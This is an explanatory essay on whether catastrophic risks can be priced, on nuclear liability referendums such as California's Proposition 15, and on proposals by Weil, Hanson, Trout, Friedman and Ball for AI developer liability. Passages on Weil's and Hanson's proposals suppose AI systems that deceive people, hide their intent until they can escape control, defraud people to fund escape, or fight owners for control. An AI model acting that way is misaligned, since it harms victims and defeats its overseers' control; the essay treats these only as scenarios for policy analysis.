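Selling a contract that pays $1 million if AI causes human extinction before 2050 would be more direct, but nobody could collect the money, so the contract is worth nothing whether the buyer thinks extinction is certain or impossible. As Andrews and Farboodi pointed out, the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date reflects only what investors expect if they survive.

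Someone who expects extinction can instead take the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still existed in 2030. This is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. The rate depends on how likely the two men thought extinction was, but also on how much each wanted the money now and whether Caplan trusted Yudkowsky to repay him. A large market in such loans would have the same problem, and lenders would worry most about borrowers who expected never to have to repay.

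A contract on a smaller catastrophe could pay out if courts and banks survived. Its price would still include the large reward investors demand for covering rare losses.

### Price, attitude or reaction

If these figures measured the price of a risk, they should rise with its probability and harm, and they should not depend on how the question is asked. The Swiss electricity survey comes closest to meeting this test. People would pay more for cover when the possible damage was larger, and less when they already had plenty of cover. But the cover would compensate them after an accident rather than make one less likely, and their own estimates of the probability had no clear effect on what they would pay.

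The answers in Wolfenschiessen look more like an attitude towards civic duty and a reaction to the offer of money than a price for the risk. House prices are real prices, but they reflect jobs, fear and guesses about what later buyers will think as well as the danger. Interest rates reflect so many expectations that nobody can isolate the one about extinction, and Jones's figure is calculated from assumptions about risk and doesn't measure what the public wants. The Swiss results could help a legislature decide whether to require more insurance, but none of this evidence shows what to charge for a small chance of catastrophe.

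## How have voters decided on hazardous technologies?

Unlike a survey, a referendum can make law. In June 1976 Californians voted on a measure to make full liability a condition of running nuclear plants, and Montanans voted on a similar one in 1978. Most other electorates have faced the simpler question of whether to have nuclear plants at all.

### California's Proposition 15

In late 1975 Congress was renewing the Price-Anderson cap on nuclear liability, then $560 million per accident. Senator Mike Gravel proposed letting victims sue for more, but the Senate rejected his amendment 62 to 34, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Accident Insurance* (1975). But voters in 22 states could propose laws themselves, as the *Science* article *Nuclear debate* noted. California's initiative, Proposition 15, came to a vote first.

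The California Secretary of State's official guide, the *California Voters Pamphlet* (1976), set out the conditions that nuclear plants would have to meet.

| Deadline | Condition | If nobody met it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1977 | Congress removes the liability cap or operators waive it, and a California court finds that victims are sure of full compensation | No new plants, and existing ones run at no more than 60% of their licensed power |
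| June 1979 | Two-thirds of each house of the legislature finds it reasonable to expect proof of safety and a secure way to store waste by 1981 | The same |
| June 1981 | Two-thirds of each house finds that plants have met both standards | Existing plants cut their power by a further 10 percentage points a year until they close |

California had three nuclear plants, which supplied about 5% of its electricity, and four more large reactors under construction. Opponents pointed out that 14 of the state's 120 legislators could close them all, because 14 votes would block a two-thirds majority in the 40-member Senate.

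Voters rejected the measure by 4,048,355 to 1,950,430, so 32.5% were in favour (Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*).

### What each side said about liability

Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, signed the argument for the measure in the voters' pamphlet, along with the president of the Sierra Club and a local union president. They wanted the nuclear industry "to stand behind its product like all other industries", and cited a government estimate that an accident could kill 45,000 people and destroy $17 billion of property. The Ann Arbor Sun's *Nuclear Power* reported that under the liability cap, victims of such an accident would recover about three cents for every dollar they lost.

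Supporters also asked why the industry needed a cap if accidents were so unlikely. The question was politically effective, but the cost of capital can make even a very unlikely loss too expensive to insure. Reason's *The Nuclear Power Issue*, a magazine article that attacked the cap on free-market grounds, quoted Gravel's estimate that $6 billion of cover would cost $20 million per plant per year. If that premium reflected only the expected loss, it would imply a 1 in 300 chance of a $6 billion accident each year. But much of the premium could have been a return for the insurers' investors.

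The physicist Robert Hofstadter, another Nobel laureate, and two other professors replied in the pamphlet that federal law already guaranteed Californians a right to compensation. The law guaranteed compensation only up to $560 million. Readers could find this limit in the state analyst's neutral summary a few pages earlier, but no official had checked either side's arguments.

Other defenders of the cap said in the 1975 House debate that unlimited liability would make it harder for the industry to borrow and would drive out small contractors, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Liability*. The House kept the cap by 217 votes to 176.

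Opponents of Proposition 15 mostly talked about other issues. Hofstadter and his colleagues warned that closing the plants would cost Californians $2 billion, or $250 per family, and increase air pollution and oil imports. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that the industry was following a pollster's advice to raise fears of unemployment and foreign dominance (Nader, in *A Down-Home Review of Power*).

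An operator probably could not have met the measure's liability condition, however safe its plant was. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) explained that federal law limited the total that anyone could owe for an accident, so one company's promise to waive the limit would not have assured victims of full compensation. The condition could therefore be met only if Congress repealed the limit, and Congress had just voted to keep it for another decade. Supporters insisted that the measure would not shut down any safe plant, but opponents had good grounds for calling it a shutdown.

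The clause might not have survived in court either. The Environmental Law Reporter said it clearly conflicted with federal law, although the requirement for the legislature to approve safety and waste storage had a better chance of surviving. Even without a liability cap, someone would have needed $17 billion to pay for the accident that supporters described. The state analyst put the total investment in California's nuclear plants at $2.3 billion, and an accident could have made some of that worthless.

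A week before the vote, the legislature passed three milder laws. One barred new nuclear plants until the federal government found a way to dispose of highly radioactive waste. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1983, ruling that a state may refuse a plant for economic reasons. No company has started building a power reactor in California since, so the side that lost the vote got much of what it wanted without any change in liability.

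### McCarthy's files and the idea of personal responsibility

The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, campaigned against Proposition 15. His surviving computer files include several of the campaign's documents, which have little to do with liability.

Hofstadter, Glenn Seaborg and five others signed the *California Scientists' and Engineers Statement on Proposition 15* (1976), which argued that the country needed the energy from reactors and that Congress and federal regulators should settle technical questions about them. In his notes on the statement, McCarthy suggested adding that nuclear power was safe enough. Neither the statement nor his notes discussed who would pay if it turned out not to be.

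In a letter seeking colleagues' signatures, Ashley, Bloch and others (1976) warned that voters were unsure even whether Proposition 15 was for or against nuclear energy. They also expected years of lawsuits, during which no utility would risk its customers' money on a new plant. An unfinished draft, *America Must Overcome Its Energy Paralysis* (1976), accused the sponsors of calling the measure regulation when they wanted a ban.

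Neither these documents nor the arguments in the voters' pamphlet proposed that campaigners should personally bear the consequences of their position. The closest idea came two years later, in a dispute about another California plant, when McCarthy (1978) wrote in *Comments on Energy Commission's "Alternatives to Sundesert"* that it was often better to leave economic decisions to companies that would bear the results. That principle is hard to reconcile with the liability cap, which spared companies the results of a large accident.

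A rule that made campaigners pay for the damage would have had the same weakness as liability for companies, which is that the damage can exceed what they are able to pay. Supporters of Proposition 15 had about $1 million for the whole campaign, so they could not have covered the $2 billion that their opponents expected a shutdown to cost. Divided among everyone who voted yes, that sum would have been about $1,000 each. A $17 billion accident would have cost about $4,200 for each person who voted no. But ballots are secret, so voters could not have been charged according to how they voted, and a legal penalty for political arguments would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

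Utilities and reactor manufacturers financed much of the campaign against the measure. The liability clause was meant to give the best-funded campaigners a stake in being right about safety, and it would have done so by making them fully liable for accidents.

Voters in Sacramento came closer to paying for their own choice. In 1989 they voted 53% to 47% to close the Rancho Seco nuclear plant, which their municipal utility owned. They then had to pay for replacement power through their electricity bills.

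### Montana and the other states

Six more states voted on restricting nuclear power in November 1976: Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington. All six rejected the restrictions, with support ranging from about 29% to 42%. The measures in Oregon and Colorado were nearly identical to California's but exempted existing plants, so fear of losing those plants can't fully explain why voters rejected them.

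Montana's 1976 measure would have required the legislature to approve any new nuclear plant. It received 40.7% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Montana Legislative Approval for Nuclear Facilities, I-71 (1976)*. In November 1978 Montanans voted again, on Initiative 80, and about 65% were in favour. Under this law, nobody could build a nuclear plant in Montana unless

- no law limited victims' right to sue the plant's designers, manufacturers, owners and operators, or the total that these could owe;
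- tests of similar systems in actual operation had shown that the safety systems worked;
- the plant could contain its radioactive material with no reasonable chance of escape;
- the owner had posted a bond of at least 30% of the plant's cost to pay for eventually dismantling it; and
- voters had approved the plant in a statewide election.

The first condition went further than California's because it covered suppliers by name and did not mention a waiver. No plant could meet that condition as long as the federal cap existed, so the measure amounted to a ban. The vote came almost five months before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't explain the swing from 1976. One difference is that the second measure gave the final decision to voters instead of legislators.

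Montana had no nuclear plants, so its residents gave up little at the time by approving the measure. The liability condition was law for more than 40 years but never applied to a plant. In 2021, when companies were promoting small reactors, the legislature repealed the restrictions without another public vote.

### What voters knew

*Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979) is the most detailed study of the California vote. Deborah and Carl Hensler, researchers at the policy research organisation RAND, surveyed a random sample of Californians and later questioned them again. Most knew very little about nuclear plants, but well-informed people were about as likely as others to favour nuclear power.

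Opponents of nuclear power held a consistent set of beliefs about how risky the plants were, and did not simply follow a political ideology or reflect their social background. The belief most closely connected with people's opinions was how likely radioactive waste was to harm future generations, and liability law does little about harm that appears so late.

Attitudes to the environment did not reliably predict views on nuclear power either. *Is nuclear power just another environmental issue*, another study of California voters, found that 35% of respondents held views on nuclear power that did not match their views on other environmental questions.

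People who know little about a subject can still vote sensibly if they follow a reliable cue, such as the position of a group whose interests they understand. In a 1982 study of the California nuclear vote, the political scientists James Kuklinski, Daniel Metlay and W. D. Kay found that citizens relied heavily on shortcuts, including their general values and the views of groups they trusted.

In a 1994 article, Arthur Lupia tested whether knowing the insurance industry's position could substitute for detailed knowledge of ballot measures. He surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls in 1988, when California's ballot included five insurance measures, with competing versions backed by insurers, trial lawyers and consumer groups. Voters who could not answer detailed questions about the measures but knew which ones the industry supported voted much like the well-informed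 group. Voters who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

For those voters, knowing the insurance industry's position largely replaced detailed knowledge of the measures. This shortcut worked because the main dispute was over money. A driver who wanted lower premiums had good reason to be suspicious of a measure that insurers favoured.

The same cue would have been less helpful on Proposition 15. Voters could learn that utilities opposed it, but a utility would oppose a measure that threatened to close its plants whether the yearly chance of a disaster was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. Scientists' endorsements were no easier to interpret, because there were Nobel laureates on both sides. Voters can learn from a cue who would gain from a law, but they learn much less about the probability of an accident when the people giving the cue disagree about it or have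 little experience with such accidents.

Campaign spending may also have affected which cues voters heard. The Environmental Law Reporter said opponents had about $7 million and supporters $1 million. California's Supreme Court had struck down limits on campaign spending two months before the vote, and the Ann Arbor Sun reported that observers then stopped expecting a close race. In *California's Proposition 15*, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric said voters rejected the measure because they found it too drastic and its supporters ran a weak and inconsistent campaign. Both accounts could be right, and the result alone can't show how much the spending mattered.

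In *Science policy by referendum*, Hensler and Hensler (1981) drew the lesson from the vote that researchers should find out what the public knows and why it holds its views, as well as what it wants.

### National votes on nuclear power

Since 1978 several countries, and Taiwan, have voted on nuclear power.

| Place and date | Question | Result | Nearest major accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Should the finished Zwentendorf plant start operating? | 50.5% no | Five months before Three Mile Island |
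| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three plans for phasing out nuclear power? | 58% for the two slower plans, 39% for closure within ten years | A year after Three Mile Island |
| Italy, November 1987 | Should Italy repeal three laws that supported nuclear power? | 72% to 81% yes | A year and a half after Chernobyl |
| Italy, June 2011 | Should Italy repeal a law allowing new plants? | 94% yes | Three months after Fukushima |
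| Switzerland, November 2016 | Should reactors close after 45 years at most? | 54.2% no | Five and a half years after Fukushima |
| Switzerland, May 2017 | Should an energy law that bans new reactors take effect? | 58.2% yes | Six years after Fukushima |
| Kazakhstan, October 2024 | Should the country build a nuclear plant? | 71% yes | 13 years after Fukushima |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Should the Maanshan plant resume operation if regulators find it safe? | 74% yes, but too few votes to pass | 14 years after Fukushima |

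The two Italian votes came soon after accidents and went heavily against nuclear power. Kazakhstan and Taiwan voted long after the last major accident, and most voters supported nuclear power. The availability heuristic would explain this pattern, but Austrians rejected their plant before any of these accidents, and most Swedes voted against the fastest closure option only a year after one.

Local politics and voting rules also affected the results. Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had suggested he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He lost by fewer than 30,000 votes. Sweden's ballot had no option to keep nuclear power permanently. In Kazakhstan, police detained several opponents of the plant before the vote. Taiwan's law required yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters. Turnout was below 30%, so the proposal failed even though almost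 three-quarters of the votes cast were in favor.

The Swiss votes show how much the result depends on the exact proposal. In 2016 a majority rejected a proposal to set closing dates for existing reactors, which would have shut three of them within about a year. Six months later a larger majority accepted a law that banned new reactors but let the old ones run for as long as they were safe. Both results are consistent with a public that tolerated its existing reactors but did not want more.

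Few of these decisions have proved permanent. Sweden's parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, yet six are still operating. Italy's government approved a draft law in 2025 to bring back nuclear power. In August 2025 the Swiss government asked parliament to lift the ban on new reactors. If parliament passes a law lifting it, opponents can force another referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures.

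### Why a vote can't set a price

A yes-or-no vote counts how many people accept an offer, but not how strongly they feel. Suppose a plant would save each of 100 households $200 a year. Sixty households would accept its risk for $150 a year, and the other forty would want $1,000. The plant wins by 60 votes to 40. But all 100 households would need a total of $49,000 a year to accept the risk, and the plant saves them only $20,000.

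The vote would also have been 60 to 40 if the minority had wanted $300 each, which would have made the total $21,000. Officials learn from the result only that most households would accept the plant for $200. To learn more, they would have to hold many votes at different prices, much as Schneider and Zweifel did in their survey.

Ballot measures also combine several questions. A Californian who wanted full liability but didn't trust legislators to judge reactor safety had to accept both parts of Proposition 15 or reject both. Some of the two-thirds who voted no may therefore have opposed the cap on liability.

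A vote is better suited to deciding whether a community consents to a risk, since it lets people refuse. Residents who vote against a hazardous plant and lose still have to live near it, but they can't object that they weren't consulted.

The result depends on who gets to vote. The Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen accepted a nuclear waste site in 1994, but the surrounding canton of Nidwalden rejected the project in 1995 and again in 2002. Switzerland later removed the cantons' veto and left the final decision on such sites to the country as a whole. A national majority can therefore consent on behalf of a village that will bear most of the risk. Some of the people at risk cannot vote at all, because fallout can cross borders and waste remains dangerous for future generations.

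People can consent to a hazardous technology without being paid. In 1987 about 80% of Italian voters voted to abolish payments to towns that hosted nuclear or coal plants. Chernobyl was still recent, and opponents of nuclear power campaigned for repeal, so we can't tell how many voters objected to the payments themselves. The vote was national, and most of those who voted to end the payments did not live in the towns that received them.

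### Polls and ballot measures on AI

Voters have not yet voted on an AI measure equivalent to Proposition 15. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, combined their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on AI. The joint proposal concerned the safety of children who use chatbots and did not address liability for a catastrophe.

Pollsters have asked about liability more directly, but usually for a group that wants a particular answer. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll on whether AI companies should be liable for harm from the technology they create. About 73% of American voters said yes and 11% said no. The question did not distinguish a chatbot's bad advice from a disaster that kills thousands, or careless companies from careful ones.

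The wording of a poll question can change the answer greatly. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers whose models caused very large harms. The AI Policy Institute described the bill's safety requirements in its polls and found clear majorities in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents to its own poll that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and fewer than a third supported it.

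Respondents with no settled view of a bill may get most of what they know about it from descriptions like these. Proposition 15's voters, by contrast, heard both sides for months and could read a neutral summary. A more useful poll would give several amounts that stricter liability might cost respondents, for example through higher prices for AI services, and ask whether they would still want it at each amount.

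## What liability rule would make AI developers count catastrophic harm?

Strict liability gives an AI developer little reason to prevent an accident that would cost far more than the developer could pay. Gabriel Weil proposes that a developer that causes a smaller accident should also pay for the catastrophe that could have happened. The economist Robin Hanson proposes a similar charge, set by a fixed formula. Cristian Trout would cap liability and require developers to carry insurance up to the cap. Ben Gil Friedman would make rival developers pay whatever the developer that caused the harm could not.

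To compare the proposals, suppose a new AI model could cause either of two accidents, and its developer can pay at most $20 billion, including any insurance.

| | Smaller accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Harm | $1 billion | $100 trillion |
| Expected harm | $1 million | $100 million |
| Developer's expected payment under ordinary strict liability | $1 million | $20,000 |

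The catastrophe accounts for 99% of the expected harm but only 2% of what the developer expects to pay.

### Weil's strict liability and punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argued that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. His proposal starts with courts applying strict liability to training and releasing powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. American courts already apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

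Weil thinks negligence is too narrow. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, asking whether they ran the standard tests but not whether they should have released the model at all. But courts can demand more than standard practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner was liable for not having a working radio, although most tugs had none. A radio was a known and cheap precaution, though, while nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe.

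If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, a victim could sue any of them that had engaged in the dangerous activity. In many states the victim could collect the whole award from one company, which could then seek contributions from the others.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) would add punitive damages to strict liability when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and tricks people into joining it, and the drug injures 100 of them, at $100,000 each. A jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Strict liability alone would leave out most of that expected harm. Weil would divide the $2 billion among the 100 victims, giving each $20 million in punitive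 damages.

That award is large enough only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the trial had a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make it count the full risk, the court has to divide the expected harm by the chance of the smaller accident:

*punitive damages = expected harm from the catastrophe / chance of the smaller accident*.

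In the example, the award is $100 million divided by 1/1,000, or $100 billion. The developer then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $101 billion, so its expected payment is $101 million, which equals the total expected harm. If it halves the chance of the catastrophe, the award falls to $50 billion, and its expected payment and the expected harm both fall by $50 million.

Weil's full formula also takes account of the accidents a developer could be expected to pay for. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a developer would not reduce its expected punitive payment by making these accidents rarer, unless it eliminated them. In the example, halving the chance of the smaller accident would double the punitive award to $200 billion.

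### Could the developer pay?

With only $20 billion, the developer would expect to pay about $20 million, a fifth of the expected harm, up from 1% under ordinary strict liability. But it would have little financial reason to make the catastrophe less likely. Suppose delaying the model would cost $5 million and halve the chance of the catastrophe. Punitive damages would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion, but either sum would bankrupt the developer, so the delay would save it almost nothing in damages. Halving the chance of the smaller accident instead would save it $10 million, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely.

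Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. His original paper treated losses of up to $1 trillion as insurable, but he told AXRP that he would start with a lower limit and let developers prove they could buy more cover. If a developer could insure itself for $100 billion, ordinary damages would apply to harm up to that amount, and punitive damages would apply to the risk of greater harm. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so this part of the plan would also need a change in the law. Weil was still proposing strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance together in February 2026, according to the event page for a Harvard talk (2026).

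### Would American courts allow the award?

American courts generally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. Constitutional due process also limits the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in ordinary damages, and said few awards far above nine times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. The punitive award in Weil's example is 100 times the ordinary damages. At nine times, it would be $9 billion, and the developer would expect to pay $9 million for a $100 million risk.

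The Court has sometimes allowed juries to consider harm that didn't happen. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said the relevant potential harm was harm to the plaintiff. Most people at risk from an AI catastrophe would not be plaintiffs in the clinical trial case.

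A state legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil thinks a statute might also partly address the due process concern, because developers would know in advance what they could owe. He doubts that courts will make the change themselves. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued in 1998 that punitive damages should depend on an injurer's chance of escaping liability, but courts did not adopt their rule. Legislatures have rarely helped plaintiffs either, since most of their tort reforms limit liability.

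Another difficulty is that in almost every state, damages for a fatal accident leave out the value of the victim's life to the victim. Relatives can sue for the income and care they have lost, and the estate can sue for the victim's medical bills and suffering before death. Applied literally, these rules would set damages for a sudden, painless human extinction at zero, since nobody would have suffered beforehand and no relatives would be left. Weil doesn't expect a court to go that far, but he wants legislatures to count the value of the lives lost.

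### What if there is no smaller accident?

The developer in the example could expect 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe. Weil calculated that at this ratio, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable harm. If there were only ten smaller accidents for every catastrophe, the chance of a smaller accident would be 1 in 100,000, and the punitive award would have to be $10 trillion.

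If no smaller accident is likely, the threat of liability disappears. An AI system that wanted to escape human control might behave well until it could succeed. Weil replied that some systems would probably reveal the problem earlier, either because they cared only about a short-term goal or because they tried to escape and failed. For example, engineers might shut down a system after it had defrauded people to pay for its escape. He also pointed out that the threat can work without any accidents, as long as developers expect them.

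*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that developers might prevent the revealing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil proposes higher punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That helps if there are such accidents and courts can identify them. He suggests that if there are none, regulators may have to approve models before release, as they approve drugs.

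### Hanson's formula for runaway AI

Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, addressed a narrower danger. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control. Hanson considered this less likely than many others did and wanted a policy that would cost little if he was right. He proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and damages of

*D = (M + H) × F^N*,

where *H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose *M*, a fixed sum above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

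- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself; and
- it stole other people's property.

Suppose *M* is $10 million and *F* is 3. If a system causes $10 million of harm, its owner owes $20 million when none of the eight conditions applies, $1.6 billion when four apply and $131 billion when all eight apply.

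Hanson told Weil that he wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Under Weil's rule a jury has to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe, but under Hanson's it only has to count conditions. Even counting them may be hard. With the same numbers, the $1 billion accident in the example would cost the owner $27 billion if three conditions applied and $82 billion if four did, so a dispute over whether the system was "self-improving" could change what the owner owes by $55 billion. Weil also objected that Hanson had no clear reason to weight every condition equally.

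The two proposals also cover different disasters. If a terrorist used an obedient AI system to design a virus, few of Hanson's conditions would be met, but Weil's punitive damages could apply after any smaller accident that revealed the risk. Without such an accident, neither Weil's punitive damages nor Hanson's formula would work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worries much more than Hanson about runaway AI, said he could see the rule helping if every country enforced it. A response on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, says its author at first considered the rule almost a total ban but later preferred it to one. It suggests that the most ambitious developers insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

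### Trout's capped liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the liability rules for nuclear power to AI. A developer would be strictly liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define such events by their cost, the type of technical failure or whether they involved biological or nuclear weapons.

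Only the developer would be liable, much like the operator of a Japanese nuclear plant, so victims would not have to prove whether a user or another company was at fault. The developer could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage.

The rule would cap the developer's liability well above what it could pay from its own assets, and would require it to carry insurance. Trout expects premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. Making one company liable also helps insurers, who might otherwise have to pay for the same accident under several companies' policies.

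The benefit depends on the size of the accident. Suppose the cap is $200 billion and insurers will cover that much. For a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $150 billion accident, the premium would reflect the full expected harm of $1.5 million. An uninsured developer with $20 billion would count only $200,000. But for the catastrophe in the example, the premium would reflect only $200,000 of the $100 million expected harm. Trout designed the rule for catastrophes that insurers can cover, and would leave larger ones to the government.

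Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects them to reduce their activity instead. Less activity is not a drawback if a model's expected harm exceeds its benefits.

Weil objects to capping AI developers' liability as Congress did for nuclear power. Congress could rely on safety rules to prevent reactor accidents because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody could write comparable rules for the most capable AI systems, so Weil wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst accidents, directly or through insurers.

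### Friedman's shared liability

When an American insurer fails, the other insurers in the state pay many of its customers' claims through a guaranty association. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposed a similar arrangement for AI developers. The responsible company would pay first, and its rivals would cover the rest in proportion to the risk each posed. A formula would estimate that risk from the computing power each company used, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

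If an accident cost $50 billion and the responsible company could pay only $20 billion, its rivals would owe the other $30 billion. Three rivals that accounted for 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining risk would pay $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion.

Each company would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. If such an accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the rival with half the bill would expect to pay $15 million a year on average. If it gave the other company a tool that halved the danger, it would save $7.5 million a year. Companies might also agree to share safety research, accept outside audits or slow down together. Friedman hopes this would weaken the race between them, in which any company that pauses to improve safety may fall behind one that does not.

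The nuclear industry's inspection body shows that companies can monitor one another. But most American utilities had local monopolies when they founded it, so engineers who visited another company's plant were not visiting a competitor. An AI developer that let rivals inspect its unreleased models could lose its most valuable secrets. Friedman points out that large law firms compete fiercely and still insure one another. But a law firm can assess another's claims record without seeing its clients' files, whereas judging a new model's safety may require access to the model.

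Developers that meet to agree on safer release dates could also collude, by keeping prices high or adopting standards that only the largest companies can afford. Friedman expects antitrust law to allow genuine safety agreements but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A narrow exemption that covered research and audits but not prices would be harder to abuse, although an agreement to delay new models would still reduce both danger and competition.

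Careful companies would pay for careless ones, because a formula based on computing power and revenue measures a company's size better than its caution. A careful company with twice its rival's computing power and revenue might pay twice as much. Friedman wants safer companies to pay less, but someone would have to measure safety, and if they could do that reliably, a regulator could use the same measurements directly.

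The responsible company might take more risk if others paid for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to charge rivals only after that company has used up everything it owns. Its incentive to avoid harm would then be the same as under ordinary liability. He also considered charging rivals earlier if bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous owner buy the company's technology. The rivals' money could then be a loan to the company.

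The pool would still be small compared with the largest harms. Five developers with $20 billion each could pay $100 billion, or 0.1% of the harm in the example. They might have less after a disaster, because investors would probably sell shares in every AI company at once.

### Misuse and open-weight models

Many possible disasters involve a person who misuses an AI system. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that developers should not generally be liable to the victims, just as victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company. Liability usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. People can use intelligence for almost anything, so Ball fears that courts could treat almost any misuse as foreseeable. But he accepts that a developer should pay if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people.

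Unlike a telephone company, an AI developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, and can watch for users who keep asking. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if security at the plant was inadequate, and they would apply the same principle to AI. This principle supports liability when a developer's safeguards were poor. It gives weaker support to strict liability, which would make a developer pay even when a user defeated the best safeguards available.

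Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have less control because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't monitor what happens next. Ball expects even a negligence rule to work like strict liability for these developers, because a plaintiff could always argue that keeping the model private would have been safer. If publishing a model adds more expected harm than benefit, liability should discourage it. But the developer earns little from most downloads, so liability could also stop releases that would do more good than harm. As with laboratory research, subsidies could correct this.

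Open models can also contribute to a disaster in ways no court would trace back to their developers. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI rushes to respond, and OpenAI's next system causes harm. The victims could not realistically sue Meta. Weil accepts that direct regulation may be necessary for such cases.

### Can courts judge the risk?

Ball also objects to letting judges and randomly chosen juries, who have no particular expertise, write the first serious safety standards for AI. Different juries can also award very different sums for similar harm. Weil answers that strict liability would spare courts from deciding which technical precautions were reasonable. He admits that punitive damages are hard to estimate. But a regulator faces a similar problem and has to decide before anyone has seen how the system fails.

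The punitive award in the example depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the jury put it at 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 1 million, the award would fall from $100 billion to $10 billion. Weil thinks errors matter little if juries are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. But that is true only if developers can pay the largest awards. Suppose half of juries would award nothing and the other half $200 billion. The average award is $100 billion, but a developer with $101 billion would pay only $50 billion in punitive damages on average.

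### Developers who dismiss the danger

Liability won't change much at a company whose leaders think a catastrophe is impossible. Weil gave the example of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who rejected the idea that AI threatens human existence. Trout thinks competition makes the problem worse, because the developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the risk.

Both would require developers to buy insurance. A developer that expects no accident can ignore the possibility of a lawsuit, but it would still have to pay this year's premium. The insurer would then have to judge the risk, and it may have no better evidence than the developer.

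### Effects on innovation

Ball reminds advocates of liability that in the 1980s, American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to buy insurance because court awards were unpredictable. He also worries that one bad ruling could delay American AI companies by months while they compete with China.

Weil replies that if developers pay for the harm they cause, they will hold back only models whose expected harm is close to or greater than their benefits. He would use grants and prizes to reward benefits that developers can't charge for. He also thinks strict liability does more than negligence to encourage new safety techniques. A developer that is liable only for ignoring established precautions has no reason to invent better ones, whereas one that must pay for any harm it causes saves money by reducing that harm.

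In his first reply, Weil assumes that developers pay only the expected harm. Insurers charge well above that when experts disagree about a risk, so compulsory insurance could stop some models whose benefits exceed their expected harm. Developers might also move abroad. Victims could still sue in their own country, but they would collect little if the company has no assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would sign one.

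### Private governance instead of lawsuits

Ball would let developers accept outside supervision in exchange for less liability. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one, and which. Members would be audited every year, and nobody could sue them in tort for harm that users caused by misusing their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if they stopped meeting the standards.

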